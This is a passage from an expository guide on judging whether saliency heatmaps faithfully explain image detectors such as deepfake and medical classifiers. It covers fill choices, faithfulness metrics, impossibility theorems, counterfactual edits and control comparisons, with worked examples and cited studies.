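For r to count as evidence of this kind, the tester must compute it on fresh perturbations, meaning alterations that were not used to make the heatmap. The values in an occlusion map, for example, are the measured drops themselves, so testing the map with the same grey squares gives an r of 1 by construction and confirms only that the program copied its measurements correctly. Yeh and colleagues prove that when the test removes one feature at a time, the explanation with the lowest infidelity amounts to the occlusion map.

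Choosing among heatmaps creates a milder version of the problem. Kuturin and colleagues tested seventeen heatmaps on one detector. If an expert computed r for all seventeen and presented only the highest, that r would probably be too high, because luck partly determines which heatmap scores best. Testing the chosen heatmap again on new regions would remove this bias.

Guo and colleagues trained a neural network to produce heatmaps, partly by imitating good heatmaps from existing methods and partly by maximising the correlation between summed values and measured changes. On 12 tasks involving images, text and tables, it had the best overall results across ten faithfulness metrics. Training for the correlation is sensible if the goal is to predict score changes well. But once trained, the network produces a heatmap without running the model that the heatmap explains. If an expert used such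 a network in a case, the heatmap of the disputed photograph would be a prediction about a detector, made without running the detector on that photograph. A high average r on other photographs would be a reason to take the prediction seriously, but the expert would still have to test it on the disputed one.

The new alterations must also be of the same kind as the old ones, because a heatmap that predicts the effects of grey patches may not predict the effects of blurred ones.

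### A study of deepfake detectors

Biswas used a rank correlation to study detectors of manipulated faces and reported a figure of 0.94, which readers could easily mistake for a faithfulness score.

Biswas divided each image into an 8 by 8 grid, removed the 64 patches one at a time and recorded the change in the detector's probability that the image was fake. The faithfulness of a heatmap is the Spearman correlation between the 64 Grad-CAM values and the 64 changes.

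A good detector gives most fakes a probability close to 1, where even a large fall in the log-odds hardly changes the probability. An earlier analysis based on deletion curves had ranked the detector's competence in the opposite order to every other metric. The choice of scale doesn't affect the Spearman correlation within a single image, because it uses only ranks and the 64 drops have the same order in probabilities as in log-odds.

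The 0.94 comes from a second calculation. For each of 20 generators, the programs that made the fakes, Biswas took the faithfulness of the heatmaps and the detector's AUC, which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen real image. The Pearson correlation between these two quantities is 0.94, so heatmaps were more faithful for the kinds of fake that the detector was better at recognizing. This is different from the correlation between Grad-CAM values and the effects of removing patches. If the 20 faithfulness values had all been between 0 and 0.2, they could still have correlated with AUC at 0.94.

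Biswas concludes that a competent detector's heatmap identifies "regions that genuinely drive its decision". Removing a patch is an intervention, so the 64 changes are real effects on the score. But the Spearman correlation uses only their ranks, so a patch that lowers the probability from 0.9990 to 0.9989 can rank first. The correlation also doesn't measure whether removing a patch changes the verdict. The test supports the weaker claim that, for a competent detector, Grad-CAM puts the patches in an order closer to the right one.

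The paper also describes faithfulness as "governed by" competence, which is harder to accept because the faithfulness analysis never varies competence while keeping the images the same. It compares generators that also differ in other ways. The main detector was trained on face swaps, in which a program pastes one person's face onto another's head. Its AUC was above 0.81 for all six face-swapping generators and below 0.77 for all those that synthesize an entire face. A face swap may leave traces in particular places, such as the edge of the pasted face, while a fully synthetic face may carry them everywhere. In that case, no single patch of a synthetic face would matter much, and the order of the 64 effects would be mostly noise. The type of forgery, rather than competence itself, could then explain both the poor detection and the poor heatmaps.

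Biswas ran a better experiment on calibration, which is whether the detector's probabilities match the actual frequency of fakes. Biswas ran the same images through the original detector and a version trained on the wrong kind of forgery. This rules out differences between the images as an explanation for the result, although Biswas points out that the two versions differ in everything about their training, not just in competence. The same swap could have tested the claim about heatmaps, but Biswas used it only for calibration and calls the rest of the evidence associational. The study also omits a common check, scrambling the model's weights to see whether the heatmap changes.

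The result is useful to an expert even as an association. New generators appear often, and if a detector performs near chance on images from one of them, its heatmaps for those images are probably poor too.

### Why metrics rank heatmaps differently

Guo and colleagues show four heatmaps of the same prediction that two faithfulness metrics rank in conflicting ways. Shanklin and colleagues expect such conflicts, because requiring a heatmap to be "faithful" doesn't determine the choices that go into every metric: which altered images to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results.

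They prove the point with a small example, which we can read as an image with four regions and a score of 20. Removing one region at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. There are three candidate heatmaps to explain the score, each with one value per region.

| Heatmap | Infidelity (lower is better) | Drop if only its top two regions remain (lower is better) | Drop if its top two regions go (higher is better) |
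|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three heatmaps scores best on one measure. The first exactly matches the score drops from removing each of the four regions alone, so its infidelity is zero and its faithfulness correlation over single regions is 1. The other two have correlations of −0.10 and −0.36. Yet if we keep only the first heatmap's top two regions, the score falls from 20 to 1, and removing those two regions lowers the score less than removing the top two from either of the other heatmaps.

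The three metrics in this table can disagree without any error because they measure different things. An expert who claims that certain regions are necessary for a verdict needs a test that removes them, and one who claims that they are sufficient needs a test that keeps only them. The correlation and infidelity assess how well predicted score changes match measured ones.

Guo and colleagues prove that if some heatmap achieves the highest possible correlation for every collection of altered regions at once, then a single heatmap is the best possible on all ten of their metrics. This would end the conflict, but no heatmap meets the condition in the four-region example. Removing region 1 alone lowers the score more than removing region 3 alone, so region 1 needs the higher value. Regions 1 and 2 together must then have a higher total than regions 2 and 3. But removing regions 1 and 2 lowers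 the score by 14 and removing regions 2 and 3 lowers it by 15, so no set of four values can get both comparisons right.

Shanklin and colleagues also examine the notices that American law requires lenders to send to people they turn down. Each notice must give the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a version of Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues show that this method always selects the reasons that maximise a variant of the faithfulness correlation.

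An applicant might have four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3, and recent applications for credit add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint effect of 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the recent applications. These reasons give the highest correlation that any two can achieve, but correcting either of the unlisted problems would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the record of heavy credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

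An expert should choose a metric that suits the claim before looking at the results. Otherwise it is too easy to find one on which a favoured heatmap does well.

### Untested behaviour and the impossibility theorems

Sometimes an expert has a heatmap but cannot run the detector, for example because a vendor supplied only a report. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some of the most popular methods, using the heatmap to infer how the score would respond to untried changes can be no better than guessing.

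Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The values add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over a baseline, which can be one blank image or a whole dataset.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the value it would get if its own function were the entire model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem applies to any rule that uses only the heatmap to decide between any two rival accounts of how the output behaves as one feature moves a certain distance from its present value, such as "it rises" and "it falls", or "it changes" and "it stays the same". It shows that the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the first account is true, plus its worst-case chance when the second is true, can't exceed 1. Tossing a coin already achieves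 a total of 1.

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and the baseline includes values outside the range in question, as a black image normally does. The second is that the set of possible models includes ones that behave in any chosen way inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

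With a single feature, completeness means that the feature's value must equal the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline, and that average depends on how the model behaves far from the input. Two models can have the same output at the input even though one is flat around it and the other is steep. We can adjust the steep model's distant outputs until the two averages agree. Both models then give the feature the same value, so we can't tell from the value which model is flat. We can even make the value zero for the steep one. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival, but that inference isn't valid in general.

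The theorem is about the worst case, so heatmaps may still work better on the models people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then checked whether the attributions showed which way the output moved, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, could do better on simple tables of data, but on images all five methods were comparable to guessing. The features in the image experiments were single pixels, and a mouth contains thousands, so these experiments provide little evidence about regions, but the proof does extend to groups of features.

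The theorem concerns what people can infer from attribution methods that satisfy two particular requirements. It is sometimes described too broadly, as when Sarpong and Commey summarize it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It doesn't cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM isn't complete. Most methods describe linear models correctly. A plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, but painting an eye grey is not a small change.

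The theorem also doesn't rule out the reasoning about the man's ear. It applies to rules that use only the heatmap, whereas a correlation test runs the model on altered images and so adds information about how the model behaves. The theorem therefore covers inferences from an untested heatmap in a vendor's report, but not inferences that also use a heatmap's good record on fresh perturbations.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times on inputs altered to answer it. They found that this can outperform many attribution methods that are more elaborate. The expert has so far run the detector only once with the hairline altered, by painting it grey, and the score didn't change. The next runs should replace the hairline with something other than grey paint, because the score might still change with a different hairline.

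## Choosing what replaces the region

Painting the man's hairline grey did not change his score, but that may have as much to do with grey paint as with the hairline. Since a model can't run with a region missing, the expert has to put something there, and the measured change then mixes two effects:

measured change = content effect + artefact effect

Suppose the expert returns to the man's mouth and tries two more replacements.

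| Replacement for the mouth | Drop in log-odds | Odds afterwards, as a share of the original odds |
|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 1.1 | 33% |
| Blur | 0.9 | 41% |
| Inpainting | 0.5 | 61% |

The largest drop is more than twice the smallest, even though the detector, the photograph and the region stay the same. Each replacement has its own artefact effect and removes a different share of what the mouth showed, so there are six unknowns and only three measurements. We therefore can't take 0.5 as the content effect and attribute the rest of the 1.1 to the grey patch.

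The score change of zero for the hairline is also hard to interpret. Losing the hairline might lower the score by 0.3 while the edges of the grey patch raise it by 0.3, so the expert would see no change.

### What a clean intervention requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions that an experimenter must meet to avoid this kind of mixture. The conditions, due to James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, define an intervention on a cause X with respect to an effect Y. Here X is what the mouth looked like and Y is the score.

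| Condition | What happens when the expert covers a mouth |
|---|---|
| The intervention alone sets X, cutting it off from its earlier causes | Grey paint does this. A blurred mouth still takes its colours and outline from the original. |
| The intervention affects Y only through X | The edges and flat surface of a patch can move the score whatever the mouth looked like. |
| Nothing that causes the intervention also affects Y by another route | An inpainting program works from the rest of the face, which affects the score in its own right. |
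| The intervention leaves the other causes of Y unchanged | Painting only the mouth's pixels does this. Saving the result as a JPEG file can alter pixels everywhere. |

The edges of a grey patch can change the model's score even if the content it covers has no effect, much as a patient in a drug trial may recover because someone gave them a tablet, even if the drug in it does nothing. The last condition, that nothing outside the region changes, is easier to check. The expert can subtract the altered image from the original, confirm that the difference is zero outside the region, and feed the altered pixels to the model without first saving them in a compressed format.

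Grey paint meets all four conditions if X stands for the pixel values in the region instead of the mouth's appearance. The edges are then no longer a problem, because an edge is a difference between pixels inside the region and their neighbours, so its influence on the score goes through X. The 1.1 is therefore a causal effect of turning those pixels grey. According to the encyclopedia, a causal effect holds only relative to background circumstances, which here are the rest of the photograph.

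An effect from changing those pixels doesn't show that the mouth itself is causally relevant, because a grey patch changes several variables at once. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed". The patch removes the shape of the lips, the texture of the skin and any compression traces, and it adds an outline and a flat surface. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026), which concerns tests of reasoning in AI models, sensibly recommends keeping the change as local as possible and specifying both what changed and what stayed the same.

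Part of the problem is that "removing the mouth" can mean replacing it with different things. Spirtes and Scheines illustrate this kind of ambiguity in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* with a hypothetical example. Suppose LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it, but doctors know only the total. A treatment that brings the total to "medium" could produce high HDL and low LDL, which makes the probability of heart disease 0.1, or low HDL and high LDL, which makes it 0.8. A medium total therefore has no single effect on heart disease. A randomized trial would still give a single answer, and nothing in the data would show that it depended on the treatment used.

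A test with grey patches alone has the same defect. The honest answers that Spirtes and Scheines consider include giving the whole range of effects and admitting that one can't tell. For the man's mouth, the expert could name the three replacements and report that the log-odds fell by 0.5 to 1.1 across them. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* describes a stricter rule that some researchers follow, under which a variable is suitable for causal study only if interventions on it are well defined. That rule would allow "these pixels, set to mid-grey" but not "the presence of the mouth".

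### Seven replacements

| Replacement | Removes | Adds | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Everything the region showed | A flat surface and hard edges | A first measurement that others can repeat exactly |
| Blur | Fine texture | Unnatural smoothness | Asking whether the model needs fine detail |
| Noise | Everything, if it overwrites the pixels | Grain | Checking whether the flatness of grey matters |
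| Inpainting | Whatever the surroundings do not predict | Plausible content made by a program | Asking whether this mouth differs from an expected one |
| Pixels from a matched image | Whatever differs between the two images | Seams, and differences in light or compression | Testing one suspected manipulation |
| Attention masking | The patch's influence on the rest of the calculation | An incomplete set of patches | Transformers whose code the expert can change |
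| Generative edit | Whatever the editing program chooses to change | Content from a generator | Suggesting hypotheses |

Filling the region with a **constant colour** requires only a pixel value, which may be black, mid-grey, or the average colour of the photograph or of a whole dataset. These choices can give different answers, so "we masked the mouth" doesn't describe the test adequately.

**Blur** replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which removes fine detail but keeps broad shapes. Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2026) point out in *Counter-DECEIVR* that detectors often recognise manipulated images only by high-frequency traces, which are too fine for people to see. Blurring the mouth can erase these traces while leaving it recognisable. The drop of 0.9 could therefore come from a detector that responds to fine texture but not to the mouth's shape. Repeating the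 test with light, medium and heavy blur would help, because a drop that already appears with the light blur points to fine detail.

**Noise** can be applied in two ways that people often confuse. Replacing the pixels with random values hides the mouth, while adding random values to the pixels leaves it partly visible. Either way, each random draw gives a slightly different score, so the expert should average over many draws and report the spread. Shuffling, a related method, rearranges the region's own pixels, which keeps its colours but destroys its shapes.

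**Inpainting** fills the hole with a program's prediction from the surrounding pixels. The result looks natural and usually has no visible edges. But as in the toy example of the textured eyes, the prediction can restore the evidence that was removed. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, give the well-known example of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. When the snow is cut out, the program paints in more snow. It paints snow where the animal is cut out too, so the picture then contains more of what the classifier uses than the original did. Picard and colleagues also show two very different masks on one photograph that produce nearly identical reconstructions, so two heatmaps that disagree get similar deletion scores.

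Inpainting poses a further problem for detectors of generated images. Many inpainting programs are themselves image generators, so the new mouth may carry the trace that the detector looks for. In the man's photograph, that would keep the score higher, and 0.5 would understate the content effect. 0.5 would also be too low if the program left no trace of its own but continued a faint texture that already covered the whole face. An older inpainting method that copies or interpolates nearby pixels would not add a generator's trace, but it would still continue the texture.

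**Pixels from a matched image** come closest to isolating the effect of the region's content. The ideal match is the same photograph before manipulation. Researchers can have such pairs when they make the manipulated images themselves, but a casework expert who had the original would have little need for a detector. The next best match is another photograph of the same person in similar light, aligned and blended at the border, though its camera and compression will differ. In face recognition, replacing the mouth with someone else's also adds that person's features, so the test measures more than the loss of the original mouth.

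**Attention masking** hides a region from the model without replacing its pixels. A transformer cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers. At every layer, it updates each patch's list with an average of information from the other patches, weighted by attention weights. Masking sets the weights on the chosen patches to zero, so no information from them reaches the other patches. The region has to follow the patch grid, and someone who can only upload images to a vendor's website can't use masking.

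### Retraining the model on altered images

Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion test runs the original model on images with parts removed. Hooker and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that performance could then fall either because the model lost information or because it was never trained on images like these.

Their remedy was ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester removes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest from both the training and test images, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on images with missing pixels, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. Poolpol and colleagues recount that several heatmap methods did little better than a random ranking of pixels on this test.

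The objection to retraining is that it produces a different model. Suppose a detector looks only at mouths, although the eyes carry the same traces of the generator. A new detector trained on faces without mouths will learn to use the eyes, and its accuracy will hardly fall. ROAR then suggests that mouths don't matter. They aren't needed for the detection task, but the original detector relies on them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that models with the same accuracy can work differently inside, and their explanations of the same input can contradict each other.

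Retraining creates another difficulty, because the new model can use the shape of the holes to classify the images. If a heatmap tends to highlight the mouth in generated faces and the hair in real ones, the model can learn to label any face with a mouth-shaped hole as generated.

ROAD ("remove and debias") keeps the original model and changes the fill. It replaces each missing pixel with roughly the average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removed region harder to notice. Poolpol and colleagues place it among the methods that followed the discovery that fixed-value fills can distort these tests. ROAD suits a forensic question better than ROAR because it tests the same model that gave the verdict.

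A blank area may push a model's output towards some answers, a problem that Jain and colleagues named missingness bias in 2022. For example, a detector might take a grey rectangle as a sign of tampering. Picard and colleagues note that the problem is somewhat easier to handle in transformers, where a patch is a well-defined unit that one can leave out.

### Rankings that change with the fill

Picard and colleagues measured how much the choice of fill matters. They took a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and scored more than 15 heatmap methods with the deletion test on over 2,000 images. They repeated the test with eleven fills, including black, average colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed considerably between fills, so a developer could make a favoured method look good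 by choosing the right one. Switching between blur and mean fill can even reverse whether a heatmap beats a control. Deletion rankings were equally unstable for a transformer.

They then showed that the instability doesn't depend on anything complicated in the network. A linear model multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. Replacing a pixel of brightness x and weight w with a value r lowers the score by w(x − r), so the measured drop depends on the choice of r. In an invented example with two pixels, pixel A has brightness 0.9 and weight 2, and pixel B has brightness 0.2 and weight 4.

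| Replacement | Drop in score, pixel A | Drop in score, pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Noise added to the pixel, averaging +0.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

For the same model and image, setting pixel A to black changes the score more than setting pixel B to black. Adding noise to B changes the score twice as much as adding noise to A. Setting one of the pixels to grey raises the score, while setting the other to grey lowers it.

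The general proof has the same structure. With a black fill, the size of the drop depends on brightness times weight, and the best possible heatmaps are those that rank pixels by that product. For a linear model these include occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients. With added noise, only the weight matters, and Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients and SmoothGrad become optimal. (The direction of that second result looks wrong. Adding brightness to a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, so the lowest deletion score comes from starting with the *smallest* weights. The ordering still depends on the fill, which is the point of the proof.)

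Picard and colleagues want a fill to remove information without pushing the image out of distribution. They measured removal by how far the model's outputs fell, and distribution shift by the distance from the altered image to its nearest neighbour among ordinary images, using the model's internal features. Existing fills that removed more information also produced stranger images, and none did well on both measures. The network also confidently classified images consisting only of fill, so patches that look empty to people still carried information for the model.

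The trade-off affects some tests more than others. The insertion test starts from an image made entirely of fill. Its rankings of heatmaps were fairly stable, but about 80% of its score came from out-of-distribution images, which suggests that the stability means little. Most of the deletion test's score came from images that were still fairly normal. When an expert greys out one mouth, the edit is similar to the early steps of deletion. Greying out everything except the mouth, to test whether the mouth is sufficient, produces a far stranger image.

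Picard and colleagues propose a fill designed for each model. An algorithm adjusts an image until the features entering the model's last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that layer receives almost no signal. This fill achieved a better trade-off than the others, but it requires access to the model's internals, and each detector would need its own fill. The algorithm also optimizes the fill as a whole image. A mouth-sized piece of it placed in a face still has a border, and the model may respond to that border.

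These experiments compare heatmap methods over many photographs, so they don't measure how much one region's effect typically varies with the fill. But a deletion score is made up of measured changes, so if the fill alters the rankings this much, it must alter those changes too.

### Black patches on breast scans

The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues shows how an artefact effect can change a test's result. Their transformer model classified scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They covered patches of each scan in steps of 5%, starting with those the heatmap ranked highest, and averaged the model's confidence across all the steps. A lower average is better because it means confidence fell early. For comparison, they also covered patches in random order.

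| Replacement | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

(Gradient Attention Rollout is a heatmap method for transformers that combines gradients with the attention weights of successive layers.)

With black patches, the best heatmap scored only slightly better than a random order (0.346 against 0.355), and the confidence intervals overlapped. One method, HiResCAM, did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the gap between the best heatmap and a random order was much wider (0.336 against 0.512).

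The two heatmaps score between 0.32 and 0.35 whatever the fill, while the random order rises from 0.355 to 0.512. Filling patches with black made irrelevant ones look important, because covering almost any part of the scan in black sharply reduced the model's confidence. An expert who had tested a single region with black would have found a large drop and could easily have attributed it to what the region showed.

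Poolpol and colleagues blame out-of-distribution artefacts and recommend attention masking, which leaves the original intensities unchanged. Their explanation is probably right, but the results do not rule out constant fills in general. Filling with the scan's darkest value, which is also constant, clearly separated Grad-CAM from the random order (0.323 against 0.476). Their "black" was far below any value in the test scans, so the problem may mostly be the impossible intensity. Many photographs contain mid-grey, though rarely as a large, perfectly uniform rectangle.

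A wide gap also doesn't prove that attention masking has no artefact effect, since nobody knows the true importance of each patch in these scans. The study covers only one transformer, and other models may react differently to black patches. That transformer classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly, but the low accuracy matters less than it may seem because a heatmap is supposed to reflect what the model does, even when the model is wrong.

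### Changes the model was trained to handle

Madsen and colleagues turn this experience into a formal requirement. They work at Guide Labs, which builds language models designed to be interpretable, and they call an explanation faithful only if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement.** The explanation predicts the effect of each intervention to within a stated tolerance: |predicted change − measured change| ≤ ξ.
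- **Validity.** The interventions are of a kind that the model met in training, or that its training explicitly prepared it for.

Agreement between predicted and measured changes is a stricter test than high correlation, because the correlation stays the same even if every measured change shrinks a hundredfold. But agreement isn't enough to show causal relevance. A heatmap could perfectly predict how the MRI model reacts to black patches that no real scan would contain, and the match would show only that the heatmap and the test share the same artefact.

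Validity addresses that problem by changing how developers build the model. Steerling-8B, the language model that Madsen and colleagues describe, was trained to reconstruct text in which a special mask symbol had replaced some of the words. The symbol appeared so often in training that it came to mean that no information is available at that position, so masking a word gives the model a familiar input. If a fill never appeared in training, the measured effect reflects how the model extrapolates, and not necessarily the word's normal role.

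Developers could prepare an image detector in the same way by covering random patches of its training images in grey. The patches would have to be equally common on real and generated images, since otherwise the detector would learn to treat grey as a clue. A face recognition system gets some of this preparation without added patches if its training images include people in surgical masks and sunglasses. An expert should therefore ask the developer which kinds of covering the training images contained, and use one of those if possible.

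Most detectors used in court probably had no such training, and the expert can't add it without creating a different model. Madsen and colleagues would say that an arbitrary fill then fails the test of validity. That seems right for claims about content. The expert may still report the 1.1 as a region effect, but not as the mouth's normal contribution to the verdict.

### When an edit flips the verdict

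Generative edits seem to avoid these difficulties because the altered picture looks like an ordinary photograph. An editing program changes a fake face until the detector classifies it as real. The edited picture is called a counterfactual example, and its differences from the original are supposed to show which features led the detector to classify the original as fake.

Ntrougkas and colleagues built a program of this kind, Counter-DECEIVR, on top of an existing image generator. It first converts the photograph into structured noise, from which the generator can rebuild it. During the later steps of the rebuilding, the program computes which small change would make the detector more likely to classify the picture as real, and applies it. Regions that are bright in the detector's Grad-CAM heatmap can change freely, while the program restores the rest from the original.

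The researchers tested it on manipulated faces that two detectors had classified correctly. For one detector they also ran a version without the heatmap, which could edit anywhere:

| Version | Verdicts flipped | Efficiency of the edit (COUT) |
|---|---|---|
| Edits guided by the heatmap | 99.8% | 0.815 |
| Edits allowed anywhere | 100% | 0.617 |

To compute the efficiency score, the researchers copied pixels from the edited picture into the original in ten steps, starting with those that had changed most. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high if the detector switches to "real" after only a few steps.

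Editing without the heatmap flipped every verdict, but Ntrougkas and colleagues conclude that the resulting changes no longer identify the detector's evidence. The program had altered so much of each picture that nobody could tell which alteration mattered. The 100% flip rate therefore doesn't show whether the edits explained anything, and neither does the other version's 99.8%.

A program like this is likely to produce flips, because it uses the detector's own gradients to search for a change that lowers the score, and with enough freedom such a search can succeed in many parts of a picture. The researchers acknowledge that if the edit did not have to be visible, realistic and well placed, the method would amount to an adversarial attack, meaning a change designed to fool the model. A successful search in the mouth region would show that some other mouth leads to the verdict "real", but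 not that the original mouth led to the verdict "fake".

Using the Grad-CAM heatmap to guide the edits makes them tidier, but it doesn't show that the heatmap is accurate. Ntrougkas and colleagues observe that the edits stay mostly within the regions the detector relies on, but they identify those regions from the same heatmap that the program used to decide where to edit. If the heatmap wrongly highlighted the mouth, the edits would still gather there.

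Some of the changes also come from the generator. At the strongest settings, one face lost its glasses, which the researchers attribute to what the generator had learned about faces in general, not to anything the detector had used. As a control, they converted pictures to noise and back without any guided steps. No verdicts flipped, so the conversion alone was not responsible. But this control doesn't separate the effect of the guidance from the effect of the generator freely redrawing the face under the instruction "A real face", because both begin at the same step.

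A counterfactual example can still give an expert an idea to test. Suppose the edited picture of the man has a softer edge along the lower lip. The expert can soften that edge in the original with ordinary retouching, without using the detector's gradients or changing any other pixels. A fall in the score would be evidence that the lip affects it.

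## Adding controls and measuring uncertainty

A measured score change means little without a comparison. If the score falls when the expert softens the edge of the man's lower lip, that alone doesn't show that the lip matters, because softening the edge of his collar might lower the score just as much. The right comparison depends on which rival explanation the expert wants to rule out.

| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
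|---|---|
| The same patch elsewhere in the picture | Any patch of this size, shape and fill lowers the score |
| A random heatmap | Removing any regions, in any order, lowers the score as quickly |
| A central blob | The heatmap does well only because subjects tend to be in the middle |
| An edge map | The heatmap only traces outlines that anyone can see |
| A heatmap of the same model with randomised weights | The heatmap depends on the picture and the network's design, but not on what the network learned |

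Only the matched patch bears directly on whether the mouth affects the score. The other controls test heatmaps, so they matter if the expert uses a heatmap to choose regions or shows one to a court.

### The same patch somewhere else

The expert copies the outline of the man's mouth, places it at other positions in the photograph, fills each outlined area in the same three ways, and averages the drops in log-odds.

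| Replacement | Drop at the mouth | Average drop elsewhere | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Blur | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Inpainting | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Patches elsewhere hardly lower the score, so a general dislike of patches can't explain the drop at the mouth. The excess is still only an approximation to the content effect. If the two kinds of effect simply add up, then:

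excess = (content effect at the mouth − content effect elsewhere) + (artefact effect at the mouth − artefact effect elsewhere)

This equals the mouth's content effect only if the control patches covered nothing that the detector uses and a patch causes the same artefact effect in both places. Neither is likely to be exactly true. A patch on the cheek removes skin texture, which the detector may also use. A grey patch stands out more against some surroundings than others, and an inpainting program can reconstruct a plain wall more easily than a pair of lips. The three excesses still range from 0.5 to 1.0, so the result still depends on the choice of replacement after the subtraction.

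The average also does not show how much the control patches vary. Suppose the expert used 19 control positions, and the grey patches had effects ranging from a rise of 0.2 in the score to a drop of 0.4. The mouth's drop of 1.1 is then the largest among the 20 positions. If the mouth were no different from the other positions, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest drop. That figure is a rough guide, because the positions may overlap and the expert did not pick the mouth at random. Control patches on parts of the face with brightness and texture similar to the mouth's make a fairer comparison than patches on the background.

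The patches must also be the same size. *From Measurement to Mitigation* points out that masking the face in a tight crop removes more of the picture than masking it in a wide shot. The researchers therefore cropped every photograph so that the face filled about 33% of it. For the control, they blurred a ring around the face and adjusted its width until its area matched the face's to within 2%. Blurring the face lowered similarity more than blurring the ring for face recognition models, but the difference was close to zero for general-purpose image models. (A ring like this can include hair and ears, which also help to identify people, so the difference may understate the importance of the whole head.)

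A control can considerably change how a drop in score is interpreted. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tested models that score named features of a bird before they name its species. The researchers blurred the body part that each feature refers to. In one model the feature's score fell by 0.437, which was 0.355 more than under random masks. In the second it fell by 0.034, only 0.017 more than under random masks. The models use different scales, so the raw drops aren't comparable, but random masks account for about a fifth of the drop in the first model and half of it in the second. Blurring the part still changed the second model's species prediction in 19.4% of cases. A region can therefore affect the final prediction while barely affecting an intermediate score, so the expert should run the control on the score that the claim is about.

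Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026), in *endoExplain*, used the same kind of control on a classifier of colonoscopy images. Deleting the 20% of pixels that a heatmap ranked highest could lower the score, but so could deleting a random 20%. They repeated the random deletion 20 times per image. They concluded that a drop after deletion does not by itself show that the highlighted pixels mattered more than others.

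### When size produces the correlation

Region size can also inflate the faithfulness correlation, because predicted and measured changes both tend to rise with area even if the heatmap is poor.

Suppose that in a test on 30 regions of different sizes, predicted and measured changes correlate at 0.80. Predicted changes correlate with area at 0.90, and measured changes correlate with area at 0.85. The partial correlation estimates how closely the predicted and measured changes would track each other among regions of the same size:

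partial r = (0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85) / √[(1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.85²)] = 0.035 / 0.230 ≈ 0.15

Almost all of the 0.80 correlation has gone because it came from differences in region area. A blank heatmap, with the same value at every pixel, contains no information about the photograph. Its predicted changes are still proportional to area, so they correlate with the measured changes at 0.85, which is higher than the real heatmap's 0.80.

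The 0.15 is also imprecise. Even if the 30 regions were independent, its 95% interval would run from about −0.23 to 0.49, so the heatmap's predictive value beyond size could be zero or moderate. The calculation removes only linear relationships with area, and it can also remove too much. If a generator leaves a faint trace over the whole picture, a larger region contains more evidence, and a heatmap that reflects this is correct. Testing regions of equal size is a simpler way to avoid the problem.

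### Seventeen heatmaps and one detector

Kuturin and colleagues built their study of a generated-image detector around controls. They compared seventeen heatmaps with a random one. Fifteen came from explanation methods, and the other two, a central blob and an edge map, were made without using the detector. They tested the heatmaps on 200 photographs in which an editing tool had inserted an object or repainted an area, and on 60 images generated entirely by an AI system.

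For each image and heatmap, the researchers blurred patches in rank order, highest first, and averaged the drop in the detector's raw score over the steps. They then subtracted the result for a random heatmap on the same image. The average of these differences is the heatmap's advantage.

They required a heatmap to beat the best control that never uses the detector, which on this test was the random control. The whole 95% interval for the advantage had to lie above zero. They calculated the interval with a bootstrap, drawing images at random from the sample, with replacement, until they had as many as in the original sample, then recalculating the average advantage. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

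Twelve of the seventeen heatmaps passed on edited images, and eight passed on generated ones. The table shows a selection. Its last column shows how well each heatmap picks out the area the tool was asked to edit, where 1 is a perfect score.

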